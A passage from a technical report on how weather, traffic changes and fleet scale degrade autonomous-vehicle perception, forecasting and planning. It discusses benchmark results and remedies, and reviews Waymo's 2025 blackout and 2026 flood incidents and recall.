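where v is its speed, μ is the friction coefficient between tyres and road, and g is gravitational acceleration (9.81 m/s²). At 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second, typical values of μ give the results below. The last column shows how fast the car would still be going at the point where it would have stopped on a dry road.

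| Surface | μ | Braking distance from 40 mph | Speed left after 23 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.7 | 23 m | 0 |
| Wet | 0.4 | 41 m | 26 mph |
| Ice | 0.1 | 163 m | 37 mph |

These distances exclude travel before the brakes engage. They also depend on tyres, road surface and water depth, so actual distances on a wet road may be considerably shorter or longer than those in the table.

Poor visibility and poor grip together lower a car's safe speed more than either does alone. To stop within a distance s, a car can go no faster than √(2μgs), where μ is the coefficient of friction between the tyres and the road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the car detects a stationary obstacle at 50 metres on a dry road, the limit is 59 mph. If fog halves the detection range and the road is wet, the limit drops to 31 mph. A car could therefore pass a camera test in fog on a dry track and a braking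 test on a wet track in clear weather, both at 40 mph, and still be unsafe at that speed on a wet road in fog.

### What weather does to object detection

Most studies score object detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. A detector scores higher when it finds more of the objects present and reports fewer that are not there. Mahin and colleagues tested five detectors, which lost 19% to 35% of their score in rain, 16% to 24% in snow, at most 3% in fog, and at least half at night.

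The small number of trucks makes the night figure less reliable. The figure gives four kinds of object equal weight, but the night images contained 2,000 cars, 829 people, 57 buses and only 22 trucks. The score for trucks fell by 73% to 91%, which pulled the average down. One detector, YOLO11m, lost 54% at night across all four kinds but 27% across cars and people alone. The 27% loss is based on far more objects of each kind, and it is still serious. The same detector found 55% of the people in clear daylight and 36% at night.

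The fog result also needs careful interpretation, because other studies found much larger losses. Panwar and colleagues used a driving simulator to produce the same scenes in clear air and three densities of fog. A detector trained on the clear images scored 0.692 on them, 0.561 at 165 metres' visibility, 0.459 at 100 metres and 0.272 at 50 metres, a loss of between 19% and 61%. In the thickest fog it found 25% of the vehicles, down from 62% in clear air. The real fog photographs that Mahin and colleagues used have no measured visibility, so they can't be matched to these fog densities. A report that a detector works in fog is of little use unless the testers recorded how thick the fog was.

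*SHIFT*, an older simulated benchmark, shows that the worst kind of weather depends on the task. Sun, Segu and colleagues trained networks on clear-day images and compared object detection with segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel as road, pavement, car and so on. Rain cut the detection score by 12% and the segmentation score by 35%. Fog cut detection by 55% and segmentation by 25%. This is probably because fog hides distant vehicles, which count as much as near ones in a detection score, while rain changes the look of the large surfaces that fill most of an image. Night was the worst condition for both tasks. Sun and colleagues found similar trends in real photographs.

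A detection score also doesn't account for the confidence threshold that engineers must choose before a car goes on the road. The detector attaches a confidence to each object it reports, and the car ignores reports below the threshold. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set the threshold so that a detector would miss at most 20% of objects on clear days. At night, the detector missed 28% to 36% at the same threshold. Lower thresholds brought the misses back within 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A car could not brake for all of these, though comparing objects across several frames would remove some.

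### Segmentation, closed-loop driving and a taxiing aircraft

Segmentation studies measure accuracy with mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, such as road, this metric takes the number of pixels that both the network and the human labelers assigned to the class and divides it by the number that either assigned to it. The mIoU is the average of these ratios over all classes. Many of these studies train on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken in clear weather, and test on ACDC, the real bad-weather photographs that Mahin and colleagues also used. *Task-Adaptive Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Weather Foundation Models* (2025) reports such a test of DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, which scored 80.9 in fog, 74.4 in rain, 70.5 in snow and 52.4 at night.

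Night driving remains difficult even with labelled training examples, because dark images contain less information and labels can't restore it. *LiDSeg* (2026) lists scores for networks trained directly on labelled ACDC images. One of them, RefineNet, scored between 65.7 and 68.7 in fog, rain and snow but 55.5 at night.

Closed-loop tests can show whether lower scores lead to crashes. In an early example, *CARLA: An Open Urban Driving Simulator* (2017), Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a network to imitate a driver in several kinds of simulated weather. It completed 86% of navigation tasks in the weather and town it had trained in, 84% in new weather and only 40% in a new town. The small drop in new weather was encouraging, but the training weather was already varied, and the graphics of 2017 simulated conditions milder than a real storm.

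Newer benchmarks include more weather conditions but do not always isolate the effect of weather. *BLUE* (2026) describes Bench2Drive, which spreads 220 routes over 23 weather conditions, 44 types of scenario and 12 towns. Each weather condition has fewer than ten routes on average, and a low score in one condition may be due to the towns or the traffic. *WZPlanner* (2026) uses a stronger design, replaying the same 76 scenarios on a clear day, at a foggy dusk and on a stormy night, for 228 runs per driving system. Differences in a system's score therefore come from the conditions, although the design can't separate the effect of the storm from that of the darkness.

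Boeing built an experimental system that steers a taxiing aircraft by estimating its position relative to the runway's centreline from camera images. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues ran it in a flight simulator while varying the time of day, the clouds and the aircraft's starting position. In some conditions the aircraft strayed far from the centreline, and in some it left the runway. Because the system is closed-loop, an error in one position estimate can steer the aircraft off course, which changes the images it receives next. Retraining with the results removed several of the failures, though only in the simulator.

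### How much of the gap do the remedies close?

The table compares the main remedies. Detection scores run from 0 to 1 and segmentation scores from 0 to 100.

| Remedy | Test | Without | With | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on fog (Panwar and colleagues) | Detection, simulated fog, 50 m visibility | 0.272 | 0.647 | 0.692 in clear air |
| Removing fog from the image (Panwar and colleagues) | Same | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.692 in clear air |
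| Adding radar to camera and lidar (Panwar and colleagues) | 3D detection, simulated fog, 50 m visibility | 0.655 | 0.663 | 0.768 without radar at 165 m |
| Domain adaptation (Sun and colleagues) | Segmentation, simulated rain | 54.6 | 64.9 | 83.6 in clear weather |
| Domain adaptation (Sun and colleagues) | Segmentation, simulated fog | 62.4 | 57.3 | 83.6 in clear weather |
| Larger pretrained network (*Rein++*) | Segmentation, real bad weather | 67.2 | 77.6 | 75.0 for an older network trained on labelled bad weather |

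**Training on varied or synthetic weather.** Panwar and colleagues trained detectors on foggy images and recovered about nine tenths of the performance lost in thick fog and all of that lost in thinner fog. This is close to a best case, because they trained a separate detector for each fog density and tested it at the same density in the same simulator.

Transfer from synthetic to real fog was far weaker in Mohamed and Huang's experiment. They added synthetic fog to 270,000 clear photographs and trained a detector on them, then on real foggy photographs. With the usual settings, the detector did worse than one trained on real fog alone. With a learning rate ten times higher, the synthetic stage added at most 0.0117 to the mAP. That gain comes from a single training run per setting and a small test set, so chance could account for much of it. People preferred the synthetic fog to an older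 method's in 93% of comparisons, but fog that looks convincing to people isn't necessarily useful for training.

The best fog-removal software recovered between a third and a half of the detection score lost to fog. One modern network, adapted to the simulator's fog, restored images far more faithfully than a simple formula from 2009, but the detector did no better with the network's images. The formula's images scored lower on structural similarity than the original foggy images at every fog density, yet they were better for finding vehicles, which is the result that matters.

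Panwar and colleagues also tested a lidar detector on a fog density left out of training. Trained only on light fog, the detector scored 0.913 in light fog and 0.755 in dense fog. Training on dense fog raised the dense-fog score only to 0.764, and training on a mixture of all three densities raised it to 0.783. Most of the loss remained in both cases because the simulated lidar received almost nothing from beyond 36 metres in dense fog.

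**Domain adaptation** trains a network on labelled clear images and unlabelled images of the new weather. Commonly, a copy of the network labels the new images, and training relies mainly on the high-confidence labels. On real bad-weather photographs, scores have risen from 55.4 with DAFormer to 75.7 with the method of Li and colleagues. Their contribution, which added 1.3 to 2.0 points, was to copy patches that the network recognises easily over harder patches of the same class and train it to give the same output for both versions. Much of the remaining rise came from higher-resolution processing and a stronger pretrained network. Li and colleagues suspect that their method is less effective on very dark nights, when the network's own labels are least reliable.

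Adaptation can fail when those labels, or the assumptions behind the method, are poor, as it did in *SHIFT*'s fog. Sun and colleagues also tested a network that kept adapting as the weather went from clear to bad and back. It improved in the bad weather but did not regain its original accuracy when the weather cleared. An engineer who uses such a method has to validate the clear-weather behaviour again, because the system has changed.

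**Sensor fusion.** In *FogDrive*, radar added about one point at every fog density, and least in the densest fog, where it ought to be most valuable. The radar pointed forwards and covered only 43% of the objects in range, and the simulator left out how strongly each object reflects radio waves. A real car with radar on all sides might gain more, although the simulator favoured radar by modelling it as working perfectly in fog.

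**Larger pretrained networks.** The most convincing gains on real photographs come from networks pretrained on very large image collections. *Rein++* (2025) keeps such a network fixed and trains a small addition, about 1% of its size, on clear street scenes. It scored 70.6 at night, compared with 52.7 for an earlier method. After further adaptation to unlabelled bad-weather images, versions using two sizes of DINOv2 scored 77.7 and 78.4 overall, barely above the 77.6 reached without it.

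Most of this robustness seems to come from pretraining. DINOv2 scored 71.5 on a separate set of bad-weather images when the researchers froze its parameters and trained only the network's final labelling stage on clear scenes, compared with 68.9 when they let its parameters change during that training. But they excluded bad weather only from this last round of training. The pretraining images probably included some rain, snow and darkness, so these results don't show how such a network would handle weather it had never encountered.

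The advantage also did not extend to every kind of degradation. The *Rein++* network scored 6.2 against the earlier method's 27.2 on clear photographs with strong artificial noise added, and 73.6 against 75.8 with simulated spatter on the lens. *WeatherReasonSeg* (2026) found substantial losses in bad weather among models that combine vision with language, and the competition study with fixed cameras concluded that training methods mattered more than model size when data were scarce. A larger network is a good starting point, but its score in snow does not show how well it will perform with a dirty lens.

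### Are past weather records still a guide?

Even if the failure rate for each kind of weather is correct, the overall failure rate will be wrong if some kinds of weather become more or less frequent. *Climate Change 2021: The Physical Science Basis* (Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, 2021) estimated that, after roughly 1°C of warming, days of rain so heavy that they used to occur once in ten years on land now occur about 1.3 times as often, and that at 2°C they would occur about 1.7 times as often. Climate records often average over thirty years, so a car maker that uses records from 1991 to 2020 to estimate how often its cars will meet each kind of weather is using weather centred on 2005.

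For most driving, this trend is small compared with the change of seasons or a move to another city. In the invented example with three conditions, increasing night rain from 1% to 1.3% of driving would raise the overall failure rate from 1.75 to 1.87 per million miles. The much larger shift in that example raised it to 4.30.

The trend matters more for the heaviest rain. Ten minutes of a cloudburst can put a car in trouble, and a daily rainfall total may hide it. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming, so short downpours can become heavier even where the number of rainy hours stays the same. Suppose cloudbursts make up 1% of miles driven in rain and cause 200 failures per million miles, while other rain causes 3. If the share of cloudbursts rises to 1.3%, the failure rate for all rain rises from about 5.0 to 5.6 per million miles, but a record that counts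 only rainy hours would show no change.

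## How do changes in traffic degrade prediction and planning?

Even a self-driving car that detects every road user correctly has to forecast where each will go next. It learns to do this from recordings of particular streets, drivers and years, so its forecasts can get worse when the traffic changes, even in clear weather.

### How a car forecasts and plans

Salako and Muhammad describe driving software as a loop. The car senses its surroundings, locates itself, identifies objects, predicts their motion, plans a path, checks the plan, acts on it and observes the result. The prediction stage typically uses a map and the last few seconds of each road user's movement to produce several possible future paths, with a probability for each. The planner then looks for a path that makes progress and stays clear of where others are likely to be. In some newer systems, called end-to-end, all these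 stages are trained together as one network.

If the car predicts that a parked van will pull out and the van stays put, the car brakes unnecessarily and the driver behind may hit it. If the car fails to predict that the van will pull out, it may be too close to the van to stop in time.

*Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) defines the usual error measures. The minimum average displacement error (minADE) is the average distance between the best forecast path and the path the road user took. The minimum final displacement error (minFDE) uses only the distance at the end point. Both measures are lenient because they pick the best path in hindsight, whereas a planner has to act before anyone can tell which of six paths is right. A variant, Brier-FDE, adds a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the forecast gave to its best path.

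### Which regularities are local?

Some of what a network learns from recorded traffic holds everywhere, such as the fact that a lorry can't turn on the spot, but much of the rest is local. Road layout determines where cars slow down and which way they can turn. Speed limits and traffic density affect the gaps drivers leave, and signal timing affects how many drivers run a yellow light. Other patterns are temporary. A diversion around roadworks may last a few months, and the number of delivery scooters can multiply within a year.

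Places that differ in their mix of vehicles often differ in driving customs too. *HetroD* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used drones to record traffic at six busy places in Taiwan, where scooters outnumber cars. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists made up 70% of the road users recorded, compared with 11.5% in Waymo's public dataset. Scooter riders weave between cars, cut queues and make hook turns, in which they cross the junction, wait at the far side and set off again when the other light changes. A network trained on cars in orderly lanes has few examples of these manoeuvres to learn from.

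A change in how often a situation occurs affects prediction differently from a change in how people behave in it. Suppose a driverless car was trained in a city where 80% of drivers in the next lane slow down to let it merge. If rush hour doubles the number of merges, the 80% figure still holds, so this is covariate shift. If the car moves to a city where only 40% of drivers slow down, its forecast is wrong, so this is concept shift.

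When the frequency of traffic situations changes, drivers' behaviour often changes too. Drivers in a dense queue leave smaller gaps and let fewer vehicles merge. A network can learn this if its inputs include traffic density and its training data include queues. If the training data contain only free-flowing traffic, the network has to extrapolate to queues.

### From one city to another

Planners trained in one city usually do worse in another. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, cite earlier work in which path errors and collisions increased substantially after such a move. Some of that loss may occur because the new city is harder for any planner. To isolate the effect of the move, they trained one planner to imitate human drivers in 3,200 nine-second scenes from Boston and another on the same number of scenes from Singapore,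 then ran both in a closed-loop simulation of Singapore. The simulator supplied the positions of other vehicles directly, so camera errors didn't affect the results.

In Singapore, the planner trained in Boston reached its goal in time in 42% of scenes, compared with 55% for the planner trained locally. The change of city therefore explains about 13 percentage points of the Boston planner's 58% failure rate. The rest has more to do with the small number of training recordings, which also limited the Singapore planner.

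A planner trained in Boston left the road in 36% of scenes in Singapore, where people drive on the left, and collided in about 4%. A planner trained in Singapore collided in about 11% of scenes in Boston. In one of those scenes, a car drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds.

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues then let the Boston planner practise by trial and error in a simulator built from Singapore's map, speed limits and traffic density, without any recordings of Singapore's drivers. Its success rate rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on how they balanced success against human-like driving. Similar practice on Boston's roads helped much less, so road layout seems to account for most of the loss they could measure. But they could learn little about driving customs from their main test, because the same planner controlled every moving vehicle. They list local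 driving culture among the things a map does not capture.

Chen and colleagues also found that a change of location affected forecasts more than a change in the time of day. They trained two forecasting networks, MTR and Wayformer, on their Taiwanese recordings and split the data in three ways.

| Test data | MTR, Brier-FDE | Wayformer, Brier-FDE |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample from the same places | 0.44 | 0.75 |
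| Different places | 1.17 (+166%) | 1.53 (+104%) |
| Same places, different hours | 0.42 (−5%) | 0.76 (+1%) |

The increase at new places may be somewhat inflated, because a random split can put neighbouring moments from one drone flight into both the training and the test data, which makes the baseline easy. For the comparison between different hours, the networks were trained on the morning rush and tested on the quieter period before noon, so the result doesn't show what happens when a quiet road becomes busy or a new kind of vehicle arrives. In a separate analysis, Chen and colleagues found larger errors in denser and more mixed traffic, and two-wheelers were generally the hardest to forecast.

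An MTR network trained on Waymo's data had an error of 2.28 on Waymo's own test scenes and 6.71 in Taiwan. Another, trained on drone recordings from China, had an error of 3.30 in Taiwan. Traffic customs may explain part of the difference between the two networks, but so may the camera's viewpoint, because a drone records everyone at a junction while a car's sensors lose sight of people behind other vehicles. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes discrepancies between datasets as a major obstacle to such tests.

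In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) converted 24 datasets to a common format, trained a forecaster on each one and tested it on the other 23, for 552 pairs in total. They used a separate network to condense each scene into a short list of numbers, from which they calculated the distance between the training and test datasets in each pair. The rank correlation between this distance and the forecasting error was 0.81. For a simple ratio of average speeds, the correlation with error was 0.62, so the difference between two places involves more than how fast people drive.

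The distance depends on direction: it was 358 when Waymo's dataset was used in place of nuScenes, a smaller collection from Boston and Singapore, and 36,602 when nuScenes was used in place of Waymo's. Waymo's recordings cover much of what happens in nuScenes but not the reverse, so moving from varied to simpler traffic should be less risky than moving from simpler to varied traffic. Country was an imperfect guide to similarity. Recordings from Chinese motorways resembled two sets from US freeways, probably because the traffic flowed similarly. An engineer could use such distances to rank candidate cities, but could not work out the expected error in any of them from a rank correlation.

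Retraining a forecaster for a new place can make it less accurate in the old one. Westny and colleagues found that forecasters retrained on a second dataset tended to lose more accuracy on the original one when the two datasets were further apart. The correlation was 0.73, but it is based on only 20 pairs and has a wide confidence interval (0.40 to 0.91). Still, as with networks that adapt to bad weather, an operator would have to test the retrained network again in its old cities.

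Other methods add a component to the planner or adjust it during the drive. *RoCA* (2025) adds a module that, for one planner moved from Boston to Singapore, lowered the collision rate from 0.114% to 0.096%. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, keep adjusting about 0.1% of a planner's parameters, partly by comparing where the planner expected the car to be with where the car went. When fog, noise or similar corruption degraded the input, this on average restored 36% of the lost path accuracy and reversed 30% of the increase in collisions. However, a human was driving in their recordings, so the car's motion demonstrated good driving. In a driverless car, the planner itself would produce the motion, so a match between expected and actual positions would show that the planner was consistent, not that it was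 driving well.

### Drift over years and sudden breaks

Traffic forecasting has longer records. It predicts how many vehicles will pass a road sensor, or how fast they will go, over the next hour or so, and navigation services use these forecasts. Forecast errors can't be converted into crash rates, but they show how quickly learned traffic patterns go out of date.

In *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Spatiotemporal Model in Urban Scenario*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained forecasters on one year and tested them on the same dates in that year and a later one. One network, STID, learns a set of numbers describing what is typical at each sensor. They also tested a plain version without these numbers. The table shows average errors, with different units in each row.

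| Data | STID, same year | STID, later year | Plain version, same year | Plain version, later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle flow, California | 14.27 | 36.76 | 16.07 | 16.23 |
| Vehicle speed, New York, 2019 and May 2020 | 4.65 | 6.19 | 5.26 | 4.47 |
| Pedestrians, Zurich, 2019 and 2020 | 27.85 | 38.54 | 33.36 | 36.39 |
| Taxi trips, Chicago, 2013 and 2014 | 13.73 | 19.74 | 16.47 | 22.22 |

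STID was more accurate than the plain version in the training year in all four cases, but the plain version was more accurate later in three of them. In New York, the plain version improved in the first spring of the pandemic, perhaps because speeds are steadier on emptier roads. In Chicago, both versions got worse by a similar amount, so discarding local detail does not always reduce the loss of accuracy.

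The 158% rise in STID's error in California is suspiciously large, and a mix-up in matching sensors between the two years would produce the same pattern. *EvoST* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) matched sensors by permanent identifiers and found much slower decay in data from the same state. Five-year-old STID models were only 4.5% worse than models trained in the current year, and two other designs were 9.1% and 17.7% worse. But *EvoST* continuously corrected all forecasts using each sensor's recent errors, so these figures apply only to models that are maintained after training.

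For the design that had lost 17.7%, updating only the numbers specific to each sensor with about a week of recent readings reduced the gap to 2.5%. Retraining the whole network on the same readings reduced it to 1.8%. Updating only the part that all sensors share left a gap of 7.8%, so the outdated knowledge in these networks was mostly local. A new network trained from scratch on that week was 12.3% worse, so the old one still contained useful knowledge. Updating the sensor-specific numbers worked about as well for models up to fifteen years old.

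Many changes need even less repair. If a new bridge brings 200 extra cars an hour to a road, a forecast that is 200 too low today will probably be 200 too low tomorrow. *Learning from Yesterday's Error* (2026) argues that new infrastructure and policy changes mainly cause persistent offsets like this, which forecasters can correct using recent errors, without retraining the model. A frozen model can also stay accurate if it receives enough current data. *Reconstructing hourly traffic on every street of a capital* (2026) uses such a model to estimate traffic in Paris from live street counters. The model's error at counters temporarily hidden from it was slightly above the 2022 to 2025 range in January and February 2026, but within the range for the same months of those years from March to August.

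A sudden change is harder to correct for. In *Share, Collaborate, Benchmark*, Caicedo, González and colleagues (2023) forecast daily passenger numbers at 147 stations of Bogotá's bus rapid transit system, using models trained on data up to mid-2018. They left some models unchanged and retrained others as each day's data arrived. Their error measure is close to the ordinary percentage error when errors are small, but can't exceed 1.57.

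The best model's error before the disruptions was about 0.08. During the pandemic, error rose by an average of 0.75 for single-station models that were not retrained, but by only 0.12 for the best retrained model, which covered all stations. That model took about six weeks to settle, while retrained single-station models took about three months. During a protest that lasted roughly a month in late 2019, no model was clearly better than the rest, and the best one's error rose by 0.175. The protest ended before retraining could help much.

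Traffic forecasts are also easier to check than plans, because the actual traffic is known once the hour is over. A car can likewise record where a cyclist went and correct its forecast, but no sensor records whether a different plan would have been safer.

### When forecasts and fleets change the traffic

A forecast can change the traffic it describes. If a navigation app predicts a quick trip on one road, drivers choose that road and it fills up. *Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced the general theory. A prediction is performative if people's response to it changes the distribution of the outcome. Let θ be a model's parameters, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data once people use that model. The model's average error in use is then

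E<sub>z ~ D(θ)</sub>[ℓ(z; θ)]

where ℓ(z; θ) is its error on a single case z. An ordinary test measures the average over data collected before release instead.

Retraining may or may not fix this. Suppose a forecast of f minutes leads to a real trip of 40 − 0.5f minutes, because a shorter forecast attracts more drivers. A forecast of 20 minutes then produces a 30-minute trip. Retraining on that result raises the forecast to 30, which produces a 25-minute trip. The next trip takes 27.5 minutes, and with more retraining the forecast and the trip both settle near 26.7. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) calls such a point performatively stable, meaning that the model is the best one for the traffic it creates. If drivers react more strongly and the trip takes 60 − 1.5f minutes, the forecast goes from 20 to 30, 15 and 37.5, and the error grows with each round of retraining.

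These equations are illustrations, not measurements. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) treats rerouting by navigation apps as an established effect and proposes estimating its size from the share of sampled drivers who changed route because of a forecast. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the basic theory is limited by its assumption that the environment reacts to each new model as if it were the first. Commuters form habits, so their reaction this month may depend on last year's forecasts.

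Driverless cars could have similar effects. A pedestrian who learns that the cars always stop may step out sooner, and a human driver may cut in front of them more often. The cars would then face more sudden crossings and smaller gaps than they did in testing, even though their software had not changed. This mechanism is plausible, but the performative-prediction papers do not measure it on the road.

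A growing fleet of driverless cars also changes the traffic it drives in. If the fleet makes up 0.1% of traffic and mixes evenly with it, about one in 1,000 vehicles that each car meets belongs to the same fleet. At 5%, it is one in 20. Encounters between Waymo's own cars caused a problem in San Francisco in August 2024. The company had added a feature that made a car honk when another vehicle reversed towards it at low speed. This worked well on city streets, but in a car park where many of its empty cars gathered at night, they honked as they manoeuvred around each other and woke the neighbours. Waymo said that it had not expected this to happen so often in its own car parks, and changed the software.

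Replayed recordings can't show such effects. At the other extreme, a simulation in which one planner controls every vehicle represents a city without human drivers.

### Aircraft encounter models

Aviation engineers face the same problem with collision-avoidance systems, which tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Near-collisions are too rare to test on directly, so engineers use radar recordings to build encounter models, which are statistical models of how two aircraft approach each other, including their speeds, turns and climb rates. They draw many encounters from the model and simulate each one with and without the system. The risk ratio is the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. For ACAS X, a newer family of these systems, engineers also use a probabilistic model of aircraft motion to compute which advice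 the system should give.

The risk ratio depends on the mix of encounters in the model. Suppose a system prevents 95% of near-collisions between conventional aircraft but only 60% of those that involve drones, which can hover and turn sharply. If drones account for 1% of the near-collisions that would happen without the system, the overall risk ratio is 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.40, or about 0.054. If their share grows to 20%, the ratio rises to 0.12, more than double the original figure.

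A description of the permitted conditions might not reveal this change. Christensen and colleagues propose deriving an aircraft system's ODD from recorded data, but they deliberately ignore how often each condition occurred when drawing the boundary.

A change in airspace rules has made an existing system's alerts unsuitable. Around the turn of the century, aviation authorities reduced the vertical separation between aircraft at cruising altitudes from 2,000 to 1,000 feet so that more aircraft could use the same routes. Above 30,000 feet, the version of the collision-avoidance system TCAS then in wide use could warn pilots about aircraft within 1,200 feet vertically. An aircraft at that distance was too close under the old rule but could be properly separated under the new one, so the same logic would have produced many needless warnings. The next version reduced the threshold to 850 feet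 for altitudes up to 42,000 feet.

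## What happened when deployed vehicles met floods, glare, a blackout and roadworks?

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had problems during a power cut, on flooded roads and at freeway roadworks. In the same period, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, widened an investigation into Tesla cars that had crashed in glare, fog or dust.

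These four cases are too few to provide the failure rates needed for the exposure-weighted sum, and no public count shows how often the same cars stopped for floodwater or passed roadworks without trouble. The cases became public because something went wrong, and most of the explanations come from the companies, which hold the vehicles' logs. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars greatly reduce injury crashes compared with human drivers, but that could be true even if the fleet handles a rare condition badly.

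### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Waymo's cars were already programmed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, and occasionally to ask remote staff to confirm their choice. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post Waymo published three days later, the company introduced these requests out of caution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

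During the blackout, Waymo's fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. But the cars sent so many confirmation requests within a short time that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the jams. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a University of South Carolina law professor who specialises in automated driving, describes vehicles that appeared to have stopped in junctions and moving lanes, with some robotaxis blocking others. Police were directing traffic by hand, and the city had advised residents to stay at home. Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

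Smaller outages were a poor test of this arrangement because the number of requests depends on the size of the fleet as well as the size of the outage. If a company has ten times as many cars on the streets as it had during an earlier outage, and ten times as many junctions go dark, about a hundred times as many cars will reach a dark junction each minute. Waymo came close to conceding this when it said it was refining the protocol to match its current scale.

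Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith had suggested several possibilities. The power cut might have taken down the wireless networks that connect the cars to the staff. The cars might have rejected everything the staff proposed. Or Waymo might have lacked a good system for sorting and assigning requests when there were too many to answer. The backlog Waymo described could have come from poor sorting or from a shortage of staff, and the company hasn't said which. Sorting matters in a jam because a car that gets its answer still can't move while another robotaxi is in the way.

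Waymo's remedy was an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Waymo also promised better emergency planning with the city and more training for first responders. The update should reduce requests to staff, but it removes a human check from some crossings. The 7,000 successful crossings are only partial evidence that this is safe, because Waymo did not say how many involved staff.

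No blackout of similar size appears to have tested the update since, and the update would do little for a surge of requests with a different cause. When floods hit San Francisco on 18 November 2026, a passenger complained that the car had pulled over more than ten times and that support was unreachable, "probably too many concurrent calls?" (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). The passenger was guessing, and the people who answer passengers may not be the ones who guide the cars, so the complaint is only weak evidence of a second overload.

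The blackout involved both a shift and a poor rule. A dark junction was nothing new for a single car, but many more cars than usual faced one at the same time, which produced the kind of queue worked out earlier with invented numbers. Waymo knew the size of its fleet and its remote staff, so it could have estimated how large an outage they could handle. Smith calls the conditions unusual but foreseeable, and had already argued, with Matt Wansley, for emergency plans that account for remote assistants being overwhelmed.

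Smith also questions what a car should do while it waits. In the standard classification of automated driving, a level 4 system has to reach a safe state without human help. Smith argues that level 3 may be the better label if a car pauses in a live traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not. On this view, the cars waited too long and also lacked an acceptable way to wait.

### Floods

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and proceeded at reduced speed. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the water swept the car into a creek.

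The recall covered 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation Waymo driving systems produced since March 2022. Because of the defect, a car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. In the filing, Waymo did not report any earlier encounters with floodwater, so an outsider can't tell whether the cars had handled floods well for four years or had rarely encountered one.

Waymo owns all the affected vehicles, so the recall didn't require anyone to visit a garage. On the day of the accident, the company used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. This narrowed the operational design domain (ODD). In the exposure-weighted sum, it lowers e<sub>c</sub>, the share of driving on flooded roads, but leaves r<sub>c</sub>, the failure rate on those roads, unchanged, so a car that meets a flood despite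 the restrictions is as likely to drive into it as before.

That weakness showed a month later, on 20 May, when storms flooded parts of Atlanta and an empty Waymo car drove into the water and got stuck. Waymo said the car reached the flooded road before the National Weather Service issued any flash flood alert. The company uses these alerts to plan its service. It told the Atlanta newspaper AJC that they are only one of its inputs, but evidently none of the others kept its cars away in time.

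Waymo said that one car in Atlanta needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were held up for a while. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer at the newspaper, was in one of the others, and a journey that normally takes 20 minutes took two and a half hours. By Knudsen's account, the car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety in a flooded church car park, and a remote agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for 5 to 10 minutes and got out by itself. Finally, it took the deeper of two lanes under a bridge while other cars got through in the shallower one, and an agent had to reverse it again.

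This is one passenger's account, but it suggests a failure that the recall report doesn't describe. In San Antonio the car detected the water and slowed down. If Knudsen is right about the speed, the car in Atlanta either failed to detect the water or didn't treat it as a danger. A rule that makes cars stop for detected floodwater would fix the San Antonio failure but might not prevent the Atlanta one.

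Federal documents date Waymo's restrictions on where and when its cars drove to 20 April. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* instead presents the Atlanta incident as the failure of a software patch that Waymo had sent out less than two weeks earlier. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of 11 May, noted that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report. No later filing with a final remedy appears to be public.

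Waymo stopped driving when floods seemed likely. San Antonio had been without service since late April, and on 21 May the company also paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Smith told TTNews that pausing was the responsible choice in the short term, but a robotaxi service eventually has to function in bad weather because everything else does. Smith also thought Waymo needed more data on floods, probably from a lot of supervised driving, but a fleet collects very little of that data if it stops driving whenever floods seem likely.

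On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded several parts of San Francisco. At about 10:20 a.m., a Waymo car stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use. Another car became disabled elsewhere in the city, and Waymo suspended service at around 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). The company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. On 22 November, with more rain and very high tides on the way, the mayor announced that Waymo had agreed to pause service from the next day (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

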